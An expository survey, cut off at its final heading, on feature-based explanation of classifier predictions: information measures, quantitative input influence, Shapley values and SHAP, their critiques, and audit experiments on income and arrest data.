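# Explaining model predictions by selecting input features: quantitative input influence and information-theoretic methods

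## Predictions, input features and the measurement of information

A machine-learning model takes a description of a case and returns a prediction about it. A bank's model might take an applicant's income, age and payment history and return the probability that the applicant will default on a loan. Each item in the description is called a feature. A feature can be a column in a table, a word in a review or a patch of pixels in a photograph. One common way to explain a prediction is to select the features that mattered most to it. Methods for doing this differ mainly in the definition of "mattered" they use.

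A feature can be said to matter if replacing its value changes the model's output. Datta, Sen and Zick based their measure of influence on this idea in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016). A feature can also be said to matter if knowing its value reduces uncertainty about the output. In *Learning to Explain* (2018), Chen, Song and colleagues trained a neural network to select features by this standard. The two definitions can give different results for the same feature, even in a very simple model.

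### Models and explanations

Chen, Song and colleagues write a classifier as a conditional distribution P(Y | x), where x is an input with several features and Y is the output. For each x, the model gives every possible value of Y a probability. For example, a spam filter might give "spam" a probability of 0.97 and "not spam" 0.03. A deterministic model also fits this notation, since it gives one output probability 1 and the rest 0. P(Y | x) doesn't describe how the model computes its probabilities, and many of the methods don't require that information. Anyone who can feed the model inputs and record its outputs can apply these methods.

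An explanation can be a list of scores, one per feature. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives an example from a model of survival on the Titanic. The model predicted a 67% chance of survival for one passenger, compared with 32% for passengers in general. The scores showed that being female raised her predicted chance, travelling third class lowered it, and being an adult lowered it slightly.

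An explanation can also be a subset of the features, such as five of the two hundred words in a review. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), who fitted 26 published methods into one framework in *Explaining by Removing*, treat a subset as a coarse kind of scoring, with 1 for the features inside and 0 for those outside. This coarseness can mislead a reader when several features carry nearly the same content, because a search for a small subset is liable to keep one of them and drop the others, which may then seem irrelevant.

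### One case or all cases, the model or the data

A local explanation covers a single prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The two can be quite different because a feature may determine a few predictions but hardly matter on average.

The difference between explaining a trained model and explaining the data behind it is easy to overlook. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrate it in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with records of 25,535 people from an American health survey. They fitted a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. They then used two methods to score how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions. The first gave body mass index a score of zero, as expected for a feature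 the model never receives. The second gave it some of the credit, at the expense of the remaining features, because body mass index correlates with features the model uses.

They do not call either result a mistake. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to. A biologist who fits a model to gene-expression data may want to find every gene that is informative about a drug's effect, and cares little about that particular model, since many others might fit equally well. In their view, most uses of explanation are like the loan applicant's.

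Y can likewise stand for either the model's output or the recorded true outcome. If Y is the output, the scores show which features influenced it, whether or not it was correct. Covert and colleagues point out that if Y is the true outcome, the scores show which features improved or reduced the prediction's accuracy. The arithmetic below uses the model's output as Y.

### Measuring information in bits

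Datta, Sen and Zick imagine a moving company that screens job applicants with a classifier. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are both features that correlate with the hiring decisions. It matters which of them the classifier uses, because a company accused of discrimination might defend the use of lifting ability as a business necessity.

Let L be 1 for applicants who can lift heavy weights and 0 for the others, let G be 1 for men and 0 for women, and let Y be 1 when the classifier recommends hiring. Suppose half the applicants can lift heavy weights, half are men, and G equals L for 90% of applicants. Out of 100 applicants, 45 are men who can lift, 45 are women who cannot, 5 are women who can, and 5 are men who cannot. The classifier depends only on L, with Y = L.

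Entropy measures the uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it:

H(Y) = − Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

The sum runs over the possible outputs. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. The classifier recommends half of the applicants, so H(Y) = 1 bit. If the applicant is known to be a man, the probability of a recommendation is 0.9, and the entropy falls to −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. For a woman the probability is 0.1, which gives the same entropy. The conditional entropy H(Y | G) is the average over men and women, so it is also about 0.47 bits. Knowing L leaves no uncertainty about the output, so H(Y | L) = 0.

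Cross-entropy brings in a second distribution. Suppose that outcomes follow p while a forecaster predicts them with q:

H(p, q) = − Σ p(y) log₂ q(y)

Each outcome costs the forecaster −log₂ of the probability that the forecast gave it, and cross-entropy is the average cost. It is also a standard loss for training classifiers. No forecast can push it below the entropy of p, and the excess over that minimum is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

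D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)] = H(p, q) − H(p)

The male applicants each have a 0.9 chance of a recommendation. Forecasting 0.5 for every man gives an average log loss of 1 bit, and forecasting 0.9 gives 0.47 bits, so the divergence of the 0.5 forecast from the true distribution is 0.53 bits. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is also not symmetric, since exchanging p and q in this example gives 0.74 bits.

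Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Chen, Song and colleagues equivalently define mutual information as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if they were independent. It follows that mutual information is never negative and that I(X; Y) = I(Y; X).

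For the hiring classifier, I(L; Y) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit and I(G; Y) = 1 − 0.47 ≈ 0.53 bits. Learning an applicant's gender removes more than half the uncertainty about the decision, even though the classifier does not use gender.

Conditional mutual information is the reduction for someone who already knows a third variable:

I(X; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | X, Z)

Here I(G; Y | L) = 0 − 0 = 0. Once the observer knows L, gender adds nothing. In the opposite order the lifting ability still adds something, I(L; Y | G) ≈ 0.47 bits. Both orders come to the same total, 1 + 0 and 0.53 + 0.47, which is the one bit that the two features carry together. How that bit divides between them depends on which comes first. (A feature can also be worthless alone and valuable in company. If an output is 1 exactly when two fair coins differ, either coin alone carries 0 bits about it, and either coin carries 1 bit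 for someone who has seen the other.)

All these figures are averages over applicants. For a single applicant, the corresponding quantity is the pointwise mutual information, log₂ [P(y | x) / P(y)], which can be negative. Learning that a strong applicant is a man raises the probability of his actual outcome from 0.5 to 0.9, which gives 0.85 bits, while learning that a strong applicant is a woman lowers the probability of hers from 0.5 to 0.1, which gives −2.32 bits. Learning gender raises the probability of the actual outcome for 90% of applicants and lowers it for the other 10%, so the weighted average is again 0.53 bits.

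### Three ways to remove a feature

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so finding out what a model would predict without one requires replacing it with something else. Let f denote the model's output, x_S the features that stay, and X_R the features to be removed.

- With a fixed value, the output is f(x_S, r), where r is a chosen default such as zero, the average or a grey pixel.
- Marginal replacement averages f(x_S, X_R) over values of X_R drawn from P(X_R), their distribution among all cases, whatever x_S happens to be.
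- Conditional replacement averages the same expression over values drawn from P(X_R | x_S), their distribution among cases that share the features kept.

Papers often call marginal replacement "interventional" and conditional replacement "observational". When marginal replacement is applied to several features at once, it can draw their values jointly, which preserves the correlations among them, or separately. Datta and colleagues define the joint version for sets of features, although Covert and colleagues list the Datta method under separate draws.

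Consider one of the five women in a hundred who can lift. Let f be the probability that the classifier recommends her, and let the fixed value for L be "cannot lift".

| Features kept | Fixed value | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| L and G | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| L only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G only | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The fixed-value column depends heavily on the default. If the default were "can lift" instead of "cannot lift", every entry would be 1, and lifting ability would appear not to have helped her. Marginal and conditional replacement give different results for gender. Adding G to an empty feature set leaves the marginal figure at 0.5 but lowers the conditional figure from 0.5 to 0.1, because only one woman in ten can lift. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features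 are independent. Strictly, independence is required only for agreement under every model. Here the two also agree in the row where L is kept, because the classifier ignores what is missing.

Marginal replacement can produce combinations that never occur, such as a toddler's weight with an adult's height, and the model's behaviour on such inputs may be of little interest. Conditional replacement requires estimating the distribution of the removed features given the kept ones for every subset that comes up, which is hard. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the choice between them as a matter of ongoing debate, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls it controversial.

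Covert and colleagues use probability theory to argue for conditional replacement. If we read the output for each subset of features as the probability of Y given that subset, these probabilities must be consistent with one another. The authors proved that only conditional replacement makes them consistent under the actual distribution of the data. Separate marginal draws would be consistent if all features were independent, and fixed values would be consistent if every feature always had its default value.

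Conditional replacement also matches the information measures. When only G is kept, it gives forecasts of 0.9 for men and 0.1 for women, with an average cross-entropy of 0.47 bits. When no features are kept, the cross-entropy is 1 bit. The reduction of 0.53 bits is exactly I(G; Y). Marginal replacement gives a forecast of 0.5 for everyone in both cases, so there is no reduction. In general, the reduction equals the mutual information only if the model of Y is the best possible one, which is automatically true when Y is the model's own output.

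It is not clear, though, that the argument should persuade a borrower who was refused a loan. It assumes that the output for a subset of features should be a well-founded belief about Y given those features. Someone explaining the data wants such a belief, but someone asking which fields of the form the classifier responds to may not need it.

### Scores and subsets before 2016

Mutual information was used to choose features before it was used to explain predictions. In feature selection for a whole dataset, an analyst looks for the subset of columns with the highest mutual information with the outcome and discards the rest. Finding the exact maximum is usually infeasible, so the analyst approximates it. Chen, Song and colleagues cite Peng and colleagues (2005) for this practice. It uses the same subset for every input, whereas *Learning to Explain* can choose a different subset for each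 input, which is called instance-wise selection.

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008) defined a feature's contribution to a single prediction as the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction when only that feature varies. Štrumbelj and Kononenko found that this definition fails in a simple case. If a model computes the OR of two inputs and both are 1, the output is 1, and it stays 1 when either input alone is hidden. The 2008 definition therefore gives both inputs a contribution of zero, even though together they determine the output.

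Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy uses every subset of the features. With both values hidden, the probability that the result is 1 is 3/4. Revealing either value first adds 1/4, and revealing the other then adds 0, so averaging over the two orders gives each value 1/8. The two contributions add up to the rise from 3/4 to 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved that their scores always equal the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that gives each player the average of what they add over all orders of joining. For a strong applicant to the moving company, the method gives lifting ability 0.5 and gender 0.

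The method fills in the hidden features by drawing uniformly from all possible values, regardless of how common each is. This makes no difference in the hiring example, since both features split evenly, but with a rare disease it would make half of the imagined patients ill. The number of subsets was a more pressing problem, because it doubles with every added feature and passes a million at twenty features. An earlier version of the method, from 2009, retrained the classifier for each subset. The 2010 version keeps the one trained classifier and estimates the average from a random sample of feature orders.

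## Quantitative input influence: replacing inputs and measuring the change

Štrumbelj and Kononenko scored one prediction at a time and filled in hidden features by drawing uniformly from all possible values. Datta and colleagues changed both in 2016. They draw replacement values from the data, so a rare disease appears among them only as often as it does in the data. They can also measure the change in any property of the model's output, such as the gap between the rates at which a classifier approves men and women. They call that property the quantity of interest and the family of measures quantitative input influence.

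To use these measures, an analyst needs to be able to run the model and needs a dataset like the one it works on. The measures therefore suit a company checking its own system, or a regulator with the company's cooperation. Outsiders who study a web service through its public pages usually have only part of this access.

### Influence on a person, a group and a gap

Let X be a random case from the population and U a second random case, independent of the first. To intervene on input i, the analyst overwrites the i-th feature of X with the i-th feature of U and leaves the rest of X alone. If X₋ᵢUᵢ denotes the altered case, the influence of i on the quantity of interest Q is

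ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

This marginal replacement of a single feature i removes its correlation with the rest but preserves the correlations among those other features.

The moving company example from the previous section shows the effect of different choices of Q. The company's classifier recommends everyone who can lift heavy weights, which is 45 of the 50 men and 5 of the 50 women. For a single applicant, Q can be the probability of a recommendation. A woman who cannot lift heavy weights has Q = 0. If her lifting ability is redrawn, she is recommended half the time, so the influence of lifting ability on her result is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5. If her gender is redrawn, Q stays at 0, so gender has no influence on her result.

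The minus sign is awkward for explaining a refusal, so Datta and colleagues also define a version in which Q is the probability of the classification the person actually received. The influence of an input is then the probability that redrawing it changes the outcome, which is 0.5 for this woman's lifting ability. Averaging this probability over the whole population gives a general ranking of the inputs.

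For a group, Q can be the recommendation rate. The rate for women is 0.1 and becomes 0.5 when the analyst redraws lifting ability, so lifting ability has an influence of −0.4. For a disparity, Q is the absolute difference between the rate inside a group and the rate outside it, which here is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Applicants count as men or women according to their original records. Redrawing lifting ability reduces the difference to 0, for an influence of 0.8, while redrawing gender doesn't change it, for an influence of 0. American employment practice compares selection rates by their ratio, with 80% as the usual threshold, but Datta and colleagues use the difference because the ratio is unstable when a classifier selects few people.

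An auditor would learn from this that the company's gap comes entirely from lifting ability. Datta and colleagues leave it to law and policy to decide whether the company may use lifting ability. They compare the case to university admissions, where test scores are a widely accepted criterion even though they can stand in for protected attributes.

The replacement value can also come from one particular person instead of a random one, for example to explain why a bank refused applicant A but accepted applicant B. If the output is a probability distribution, the analyst can measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead of subtraction.

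### When changing one input changes nothing

The 2016 measure had a predecessor that needed no access to the classifier. Datta, Datta and colleagues, in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015), worked from a fixed table of cases a with known outcomes v(a), and measured the influence of feature i as

χᵢ = Σ_a Σ_b |v(a₋ᵢ, b) − v(a)|

Here a runs over the cases in the table, and b runs over the values of feature i for which the altered case (a₋ᵢ, b) is also in the table. For outcomes of 0 and 1, χᵢ counts how often two recorded cases differ only in feature i and have different outcomes.

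A version of this measure was tested on Google's display advertising. Twelve profiles covered every combination of two genders, three age bands and two languages, and 1,200 simulated browsers with these profiles collected 32,451 ads. As might be expected, the highest influence of any feature on a single ad was that of language on an ad in Spanish, at 0.167. The average influence of language across all ads was 0.033.

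The experiment worked because the researchers could create every profile. An ordinary dataset may contain no two cases that differ in exactly one feature, as the 2015 paper acknowledges. Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, encountered this problem in a dataset of 12,156 photographs of faces, each with 2,304 pixels. No two photographs differed in exactly one pixel, so the 2015 measure gave every pixel an influence of zero.

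An analyst with access to the classifier can solve this problem by making up the missing cases, but changing one feature may still have no effect. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on the adult dataset, a standard extract of American census records, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They measured each input's individual influence on the prediction for 19,537 people. For more than half of them, no single input had any influence.

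Replacing one input at a time may not change the result, even when the result depends on those inputs. Suppose a classifier gives a positive result only to people who are old and have a high income. For a young person with a low income, replacing only the age doesn't help, because the income is still low, and replacing only the income doesn't help, because the person is still young. It would be odd to conclude that neither input affects the result, since replacing both can make it positive.

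Datta and colleagues respond by redrawing several inputs together. For a set S of inputs, the set influence is

ι(S) = Q(X) − Q(X₋S U_S)

All the replacement values in S come from the same second case U, so their correlations with one another survive. The marginal influence of i over a set S that does not contain it is what redrawing i adds once S has been redrawn:

ι(i, S) = ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S)

Now suppose that age and income are independent, that half the population is old and half has a high income, and that Q is the probability of the classification the person actually received. For the young person with a low income, redrawing both inputs produces an old person with a high income a quarter of the time. The pair therefore has an influence of 1/4, though each input alone has an influence of 0. Whichever input is redrawn first adds 0 and the other adds 1/4, so averaging over the two orders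 gives each input 1/8.

| Person | Redraw age | Redraw income | Redraw both | Average for age | Average for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low income | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Old, low income | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/8 | 3/8 |
| Old, high income | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

For the old person with a low income, who gets a negative result, income scores 3/8 and age scores −1/8. Age's score is negative because being old counted in this person's favour. When income is already random, making age random too lowers the chance of a positive result from 1/2 to 1/4.

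### Dividing influence with the Shapley value

Averaging over orders is the Shapley value again. With n inputs, the share of input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ι(i, S)

where S runs over all sets of inputs that leave out i. The weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Datta and colleagues justify this choice by listing three conditions that a fair division should meet. Symmetry requires equal scores for two inputs that add the same amount to every set containing neither. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the influence of all the inputs together. Monotonicity compares two situations, such as two loan applications by the same person. If gender adds at least as much to every set of inputs in the first application as in the second, its score must be at least as high in the first. H. Peyton Young proved in 1985 that only the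 Shapley value meets all three conditions.

When Q is the probability of the actual classification, efficiency makes the scores add up to the share of the population with a different result, because redrawing every input amounts to replacing the person with a random one. If a bank approves 95% of applicants, the scores for an approval add up to 0.05 and those for a refusal add up to 0.95. A score of 0.04 is therefore 80% of the total for an approval but only about 4% of the total for a refusal.

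Lloyd Shapley's own characterisation from 1953 used additivity instead of monotonicity, and also required that an input which never changes anything score zero. Additivity means that the influence on the sum of two quantities equals the sum of the influences on each. Datta and colleagues reject additivity as unnatural. They argue that under additivity, multiplying the quantity of interest by a constant would multiply every influence by that constant, which they find hard to justify.

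However, the Shapley value is additive whichever axioms one derives it from, so anyone who accepts Young's three conditions also accepts additivity. The objection to scaling also seems weak, since an analyst who switched from fractions to percentages would expect every influence to grow a hundredfold. Additivity can even be convenient. If a model averages the outputs of a hundred decision trees, an input's score for one prediction is the average of its scores in those trees.

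Their suspicion may go back to the 2015 measure, for which additivity does force every influence to be 0. That measure required a feature's influence to stay the same when its values were relabelled, for example by swapping "male" and "female" throughout. Suppose the table contains every possible case, and call a table "one-case" if a single case has outcome 1 and all others have outcome 0. Because relabelling can't change influence, feature i must have the same influence, k, in all one-case tables that differ only in the value of i. Now consider the table that gives outcome 1 to every case with one particular combination of the other features, and 0 to the rest. Feature i makes no difference in this table, so its influence is 0. By additivity its influence is also k times the number of values i can take, so k must be 0. Every other table is a weighted sum of one-case tables, so every influence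 is 0. The proof doesn't carry over to the 2016 paper, because redrawing a feature and keeping it aren't interchangeable in the way two labels are.

The Banzhaf and Deegan-Packel indices are alternatives to the Shapley value. The Banzhaf index, which comes from the study of voting power, weights every set S equally. If a rule requires three independent conditions, each met with probability 1/2, and a person meets none of them, only redrawing all three inputs can change the result, with probability 1/8. The Shapley value of each input is 1/24, while the Banzhaf index of each is 1/32, so the Banzhaf total of 3/32 falls short of 1/8. The Deegan-Packel index considers only the smallest sets that can change the result, divides the credit equally within each, and averages over those sets. If eleven voters all choose the same candidate, six of them would have to switch to change the winner. For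 each of the 462 possible sets of six, members get 1/6 and everyone else gets nothing, which averages out at 1/11 for every voter. Datta and colleagues describe the choice of measure as a modelling decision that depends on which interventions are plausible, and they use the Shapley value in all their experiments.

### The link to SHAP

SHAP (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) also explains single predictions with Shapley values and became far better known. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compares the two methods. SHAP's definition uses conditional replacement, but its general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, in practice uses marginal replacement, because it draws values for the missing features independently of the ones it keeps.

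SHAP starts with an empty set and adds known features, whereas Datta and colleagues start with all features known and redraw them one after another. Averaging over all orders removes this difference because the average includes the reverse of each order. Given the same data to draw from, KernelSHAP and the Shapley version of input influence therefore estimate the same number for a single prediction. The 2016 method's definition redraws a set of features jointly, but Kumar and colleagues describe it as redrawing each feature separately and so see a slight difference from SHAP. Quantitative input influence can also measure influence on a group or a disparity, which SHAP's explanation of one prediction does not do.

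The SHAP software's estimates can rank features differently from the exact Shapley values. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared the two rankings on 3,200 inputs to small yes-or-no classifiers. The rankings agreed completely on 113 inputs, or 3.5%.

### Objections to Shapley values as explanations

Some critics object that marginal replacement can create impossible cases. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two, and Sliwinski and colleagues describe a medical classifier that has to give predictions for pregnant men. Kumar and colleagues also cite work by Slack and others, who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminate on realistic cases but not on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations look fair.

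Conditional replacement avoids impossible cases, but it is hard to estimate. Kumar and colleagues also show that, under it, adding an exact copy of one feature can change the scores of the others, even though the model's predictions stay the same. Marginal replacement avoids this problem if the model ignores the copy, which then scores zero. Sliwinski and colleagues do not query the classifier at all. Their measure adds up the directions from a person towards recorded cases with the same result and away from those with a different one, usually giving nearby cases more weight. It worked acceptably on a typical photograph of a face but failed on a tilted one, because the data held too few similar images.

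A second group of objections would hold even if all features were independent. Kumar and colleagues consider a model that multiplies its inputs, each with an average of zero. If any input is unknown, the expected output is zero, so only the complete set has a nonzero value, and the Shapley value divides the output equally. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each input gets 1/2. They regard this as uninformative. The equal split is arguably right, since replacing either input with its average makes the product zero, but it doesn't help someone decide which input to adjust. Adding 1 to the smaller input raises the output by 10, while adding 1 to the larger raises it by 0.1.

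The same mismatch appears with a single input. Let the model be f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A person with x = 1 gets the output 2, and the average output is 0, so the score of x is +2. The value x = 1 is already the best possible, but this person might conclude from the score that a higher x would help. Datta and colleagues had hoped that explanations of adverse decisions could show people how to reverse them. I think the criticism is decisive on this point, because the score measures the difference from the average case and doesn't show how to change x to improve the output.

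Kumar and colleagues also cite two user studies. In one, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP's output represents but still relied on it when judging whether a model was ready for use. The other found no evidence that SHAP helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Kumar and colleagues accept that the scores match intuition for linear models with independent features, where each score is the feature's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the feature's value and its average.

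Huang and Marques-Silva use logic to criticize Shapley values. Their example has three inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The output is x₂ if x₁ is 1 and x₃ if x₁ is 0, so x₁ is a control-flow feature, one that decides which other features matter. For the case (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 are enough to guarantee it. They call x₃ irrelevant because no smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output contains it, yet its Shapley value is 1/8. For the case (1, 1, 1), x₁ belongs to one of the smallest sets that guarantee the output, x₁ = x₂ = 1, but its Shapley value is 0.

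They also searched functions of four inputs and found cases in which an irrelevant input has a non-zero score while a relevant one scores zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of inputs. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes the problem to the averaging, which includes sets of features that should not count toward an explanation.

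The 1/8 is easier to defend than the 0. In half of the population, x₁ is 0 and x₃ decides the output. The Shapley value compares this case with the whole population, so it gives x₃ credit for what it would do if x₁ were different. If x₁ were 1 in nine cases out of ten, the score of x₃ would fall from 1/8 to 1/40. This credit may help explain what distinguishes this case from the average, but it does not help explain what settled this decision.

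In (1, 1, 1), by contrast, the first input scores 0 because its effects cancel out. Once x₂ = 1 is known, learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1. Once x₃ = 1 is known, the same information lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2. These two changes have equal weight in the average, so they add up to zero. An input that never affects the output must score zero, but an input that does affect it can score zero too.

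As an alternative, Huang and Marques-Silva suggest listing all the smallest guarantees of a prediction and ranking the inputs by how often they appear in these guarantees, with shorter guarantees given more weight. This is similar to the Deegan-Packel index, which Datta and colleagues had described in an appendix. The ranking is hard to compute because the number of guarantees can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

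### Experiments with income and arrests

Datta and colleagues tested their measures on two prediction systems, neither of which was in real use. One was the income classifier. The other predicted whether a person had a history of arrests, as a stand-in for predictive policing, using data from a long-running American survey of people born between 1980 and 1984.

On average across everyone, marital status had the most influence on predicted income, ahead of occupation, and drug history had the most influence on predicted arrests. The paper plots influence on group disparity as the gap after the redraw minus the gap before it, which reverses the sign of its own definition. Redrawing marital status narrowed the income classifier's gap between the sexes by 0.09, and redrawing sex itself narrowed it by 0.07. Redrawing relationship, a person's role in the household, widened the gap by 0.09.

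For arrests, redrawing drug history widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08, and redrawing smoking history widened it by 0.05. Redrawing any of the other four inputs, including race, changed the gap by 0.01 or less. On these figures, using drug history made the predictions more equal, even though drug history correlates with race.

Datta and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude from the income results that a classifier that didn't use the gap-widening inputs would be fairer. Redrawing an input such as marital status leaves the rest of the classifier unchanged, but a classifier trained without that input could use correlated ones instead. They make a similar point about protected attributes, warning that withholding them from a classifier doesn't prevent discrimination.

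In another experiment, they built discrimination into the classifier so that they knew what the measure should detect. They assigned ZIP codes to people at random and designated a fraction f of the codes as discriminatory. Everyone from the protected group who lived in one of these codes automatically received a negative result. As f rose, the influence of gender on the income classifier's results grew almost in proportion, while the influence of marital status declined because it could change fewer people's results. This confirms that the measure can detect discrimination in the easy case, where the rule refers to gender directly.

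Reports on three individuals use the Shapley version. Mr. X is 23, was born in Vietnam, has never married, left school after the eleventh grade and works in craft and repair. The classifier predicted a low income for him despite capital gains of $14,344, although only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. According to his report, marital status, relationship and education contributed most to the prediction, rather than ethnicity or country of origin, as he might suspect. Mr. Y had even higher gains and only a preschool education, but his occupation, in farming and fishing, counted most against him. The other classifier predicted a history of arrests for Mr. Z, although he had never used drugs or smoked. His race, birth year and gender were the main contributors.

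Mr. Z's report is the most useful of the three because it shows a classifier using race against someone with neither of the usual warning signs. However, there is no independent standard for checking any of the reports, and Datta and colleagues did not test whether people like Mr. X would understand them.

### Sampling and computing time

An exact Shapley value requires the influence of every subset, and the thirteen inputs of the income data already have 8,192. Each of those influences is an average over all possible replacements. Datta and colleagues estimate both by random sampling. For an average of n independent samples that lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error of ε or more to 2e^(−2nε²). To keep that probability below δ, it is enough to take

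n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The number of samples doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so a million records need no more samples than a thousand. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, about 18,400 samples are enough. Datta and colleagues used 37,000 because they calculated with a weaker form of the inequality. However, single contributions to a Shapley value can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and for this wider range the inequality gives four times 18,400, or about 74,000 samples.

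They measured these times, in seconds, for 37,000 samples on an ordinary computer:

| Measure | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Decision forest | Kernel SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on group disparity | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 234.93 |
| Average influence | 0.85 | 0.77 | 1.12 | 322.82 |
| Individual report, Shapley | 6.85 | 7.78 | 9.30 | 2,522.3 |
| Individual report, Banzhaf | 6.77 | 7.64 | 10.34 | 2,413.3 |

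A kernel SVM (support vector machine) compares each new case with many stored ones, so every query is slow. One individual report took 42 minutes. Essentially all of the method's running time is spent running the model tens of thousands of times.

### Privacy

An influence score depends on the records that supply the replacement values, so publishing it might reveal something about the people in them. Datta and colleagues guard against this with differential privacy. A randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. The standard method adds random noise from a sharply peaked Laplace distribution, whose scale is the score's sensitivity (the most that one record can change it) divided by ε.

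Most of the measures have very low sensitivity. In a dataset of |D| records, one record can change the influence on an individual's result by at most 1/|D|, and the average influence by at most 2/|D|. Using a random sample of the records improves privacy further. For example, a procedure that is 1-differentially private on the full data becomes 0.2-differentially private when it runs on a random tenth of the records.

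Disparity is the exception, because one record can considerably change the rate of a small group. Its sensitivity is 2 divided by the number of people in the group or outside it, whichever is smaller. Datta and colleagues set ε to 1, treated a score as useless if the noise exceeded 0.005, and calculated the probability of that happening. For men and women in the income data, the probability was negligible. For the 311 people recorded as American Indian or Eskimo it was 0.08, and for the 271 recorded as "other" it was 0.13.

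The true figures are probably worse. Laplace noise with scale b exceeds a threshold t with probability e^(−t/b). With the paper's stated sensitivity, this probability is 0.46 for the group of 311 and 0.51 for the group of 271. Even for the 1,039 Asian and Pacific Islander people, it is 0.07, compared with 0.00006 in the paper. Noise on this scale would leave a disparity influence of 0.09 visible but hide one of 0.01. Private scores are least precise for small minorities, and auditors often care most about discrimination against these groups.

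The guarantee also covers only the people whose records supply the replacement values, and it treats the classifier as fixed. But earlier research had shown that a model's predictions alone can reveal whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Strobel (2019), in *Aspects of Transparency in Machine Learning*, asked whether explanations leak the same kind of information. His preliminary answer was that some types do in some situations, although his short summary doesn't name them or give figures.

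## Correlated inputs: when influence and information disagree

The moving company's classifier recommends an applicant exactly when the applicant can lift heavy weights. Gender carries 0.53 bits of information about its decisions but has no influence on them. A second classifier that ignored lifting ability and recommended each man with probability 0.9 and each woman with probability 0.1 would recommend the same proportions of men and women as the original.

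| | Uses only lifting ability | Uses only gender |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation rates for men and women | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Mutual information between gender and decision | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Influence of gender on the gap | 0 | 0.8 |
| Influence of lifting ability on the gap | 0.8 | 0 |

Mutual information depends only on how often each gender goes with each decision, so it is the same for both classifiers. It measures how well someone who knew an applicant's gender could guess the decision. The influence of gender measures how much a classifier uses the gender entry directly, while the influence of lifting ability on the gap between men and women measures use through a proxy, an input that stands in for gender. In a discrimination case, the mutual information would show that decisions are associated with gender, and the two influences would show whether the association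 comes from direct use, the proxy, or both.

### Classifiers trained with and without gender

Datta and colleagues looked for the same divergence in real data. They trained four kinds of classifier on their income and arrest data, with and without gender as an input.

| Classifier and data | Mutual information, with gender | Mutual information, without gender | Influence, with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
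| Logistic regression, income | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Logistic regression, arrests | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.135 |
| Kernel SVM, income | 0.046 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Kernel SVM, arrests | 0.047 | 0.053 | 0.149 |
| Decision tree, income | 0.043 | 0.042 | 0.023 |
| Decision tree, arrests | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.116 |
| Random forest, income | 0.044 | 0.043 | 0.012 |
| Random forest, arrests | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.109 |

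Without gender among the inputs, its influence is 0 in every row, because an input that a classifier never receives can't change the output. But the mutual information hardly changed, and it rose in two of the eight comparisons. The correlation between gender and the decision also rose in two. Evidently the other inputs contain enough information about gender to reproduce nearly all of the association. An auditor who deleted the gender column and then measured only the influence of gender would clear a classifier whose decisions were about as predictable from gender as before.

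The table also shows that mutual information is a poor measure of how much a classifier uses an input. The two random forests have similar mutual information values, 0.044 and 0.053, but gender has nine times as much influence in the arrest forest as in the income forest.

Datta and colleagues report another measure of disparity between the sexes, which rose in four of the eight comparisons. The rise is hard to interpret. Their text describes the measure as a ratio of approval rates, in which case a rise would mean less inequality, but their caption describes it as a disparity, in which case a rise would mean more.

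### The sense in which influence is causal

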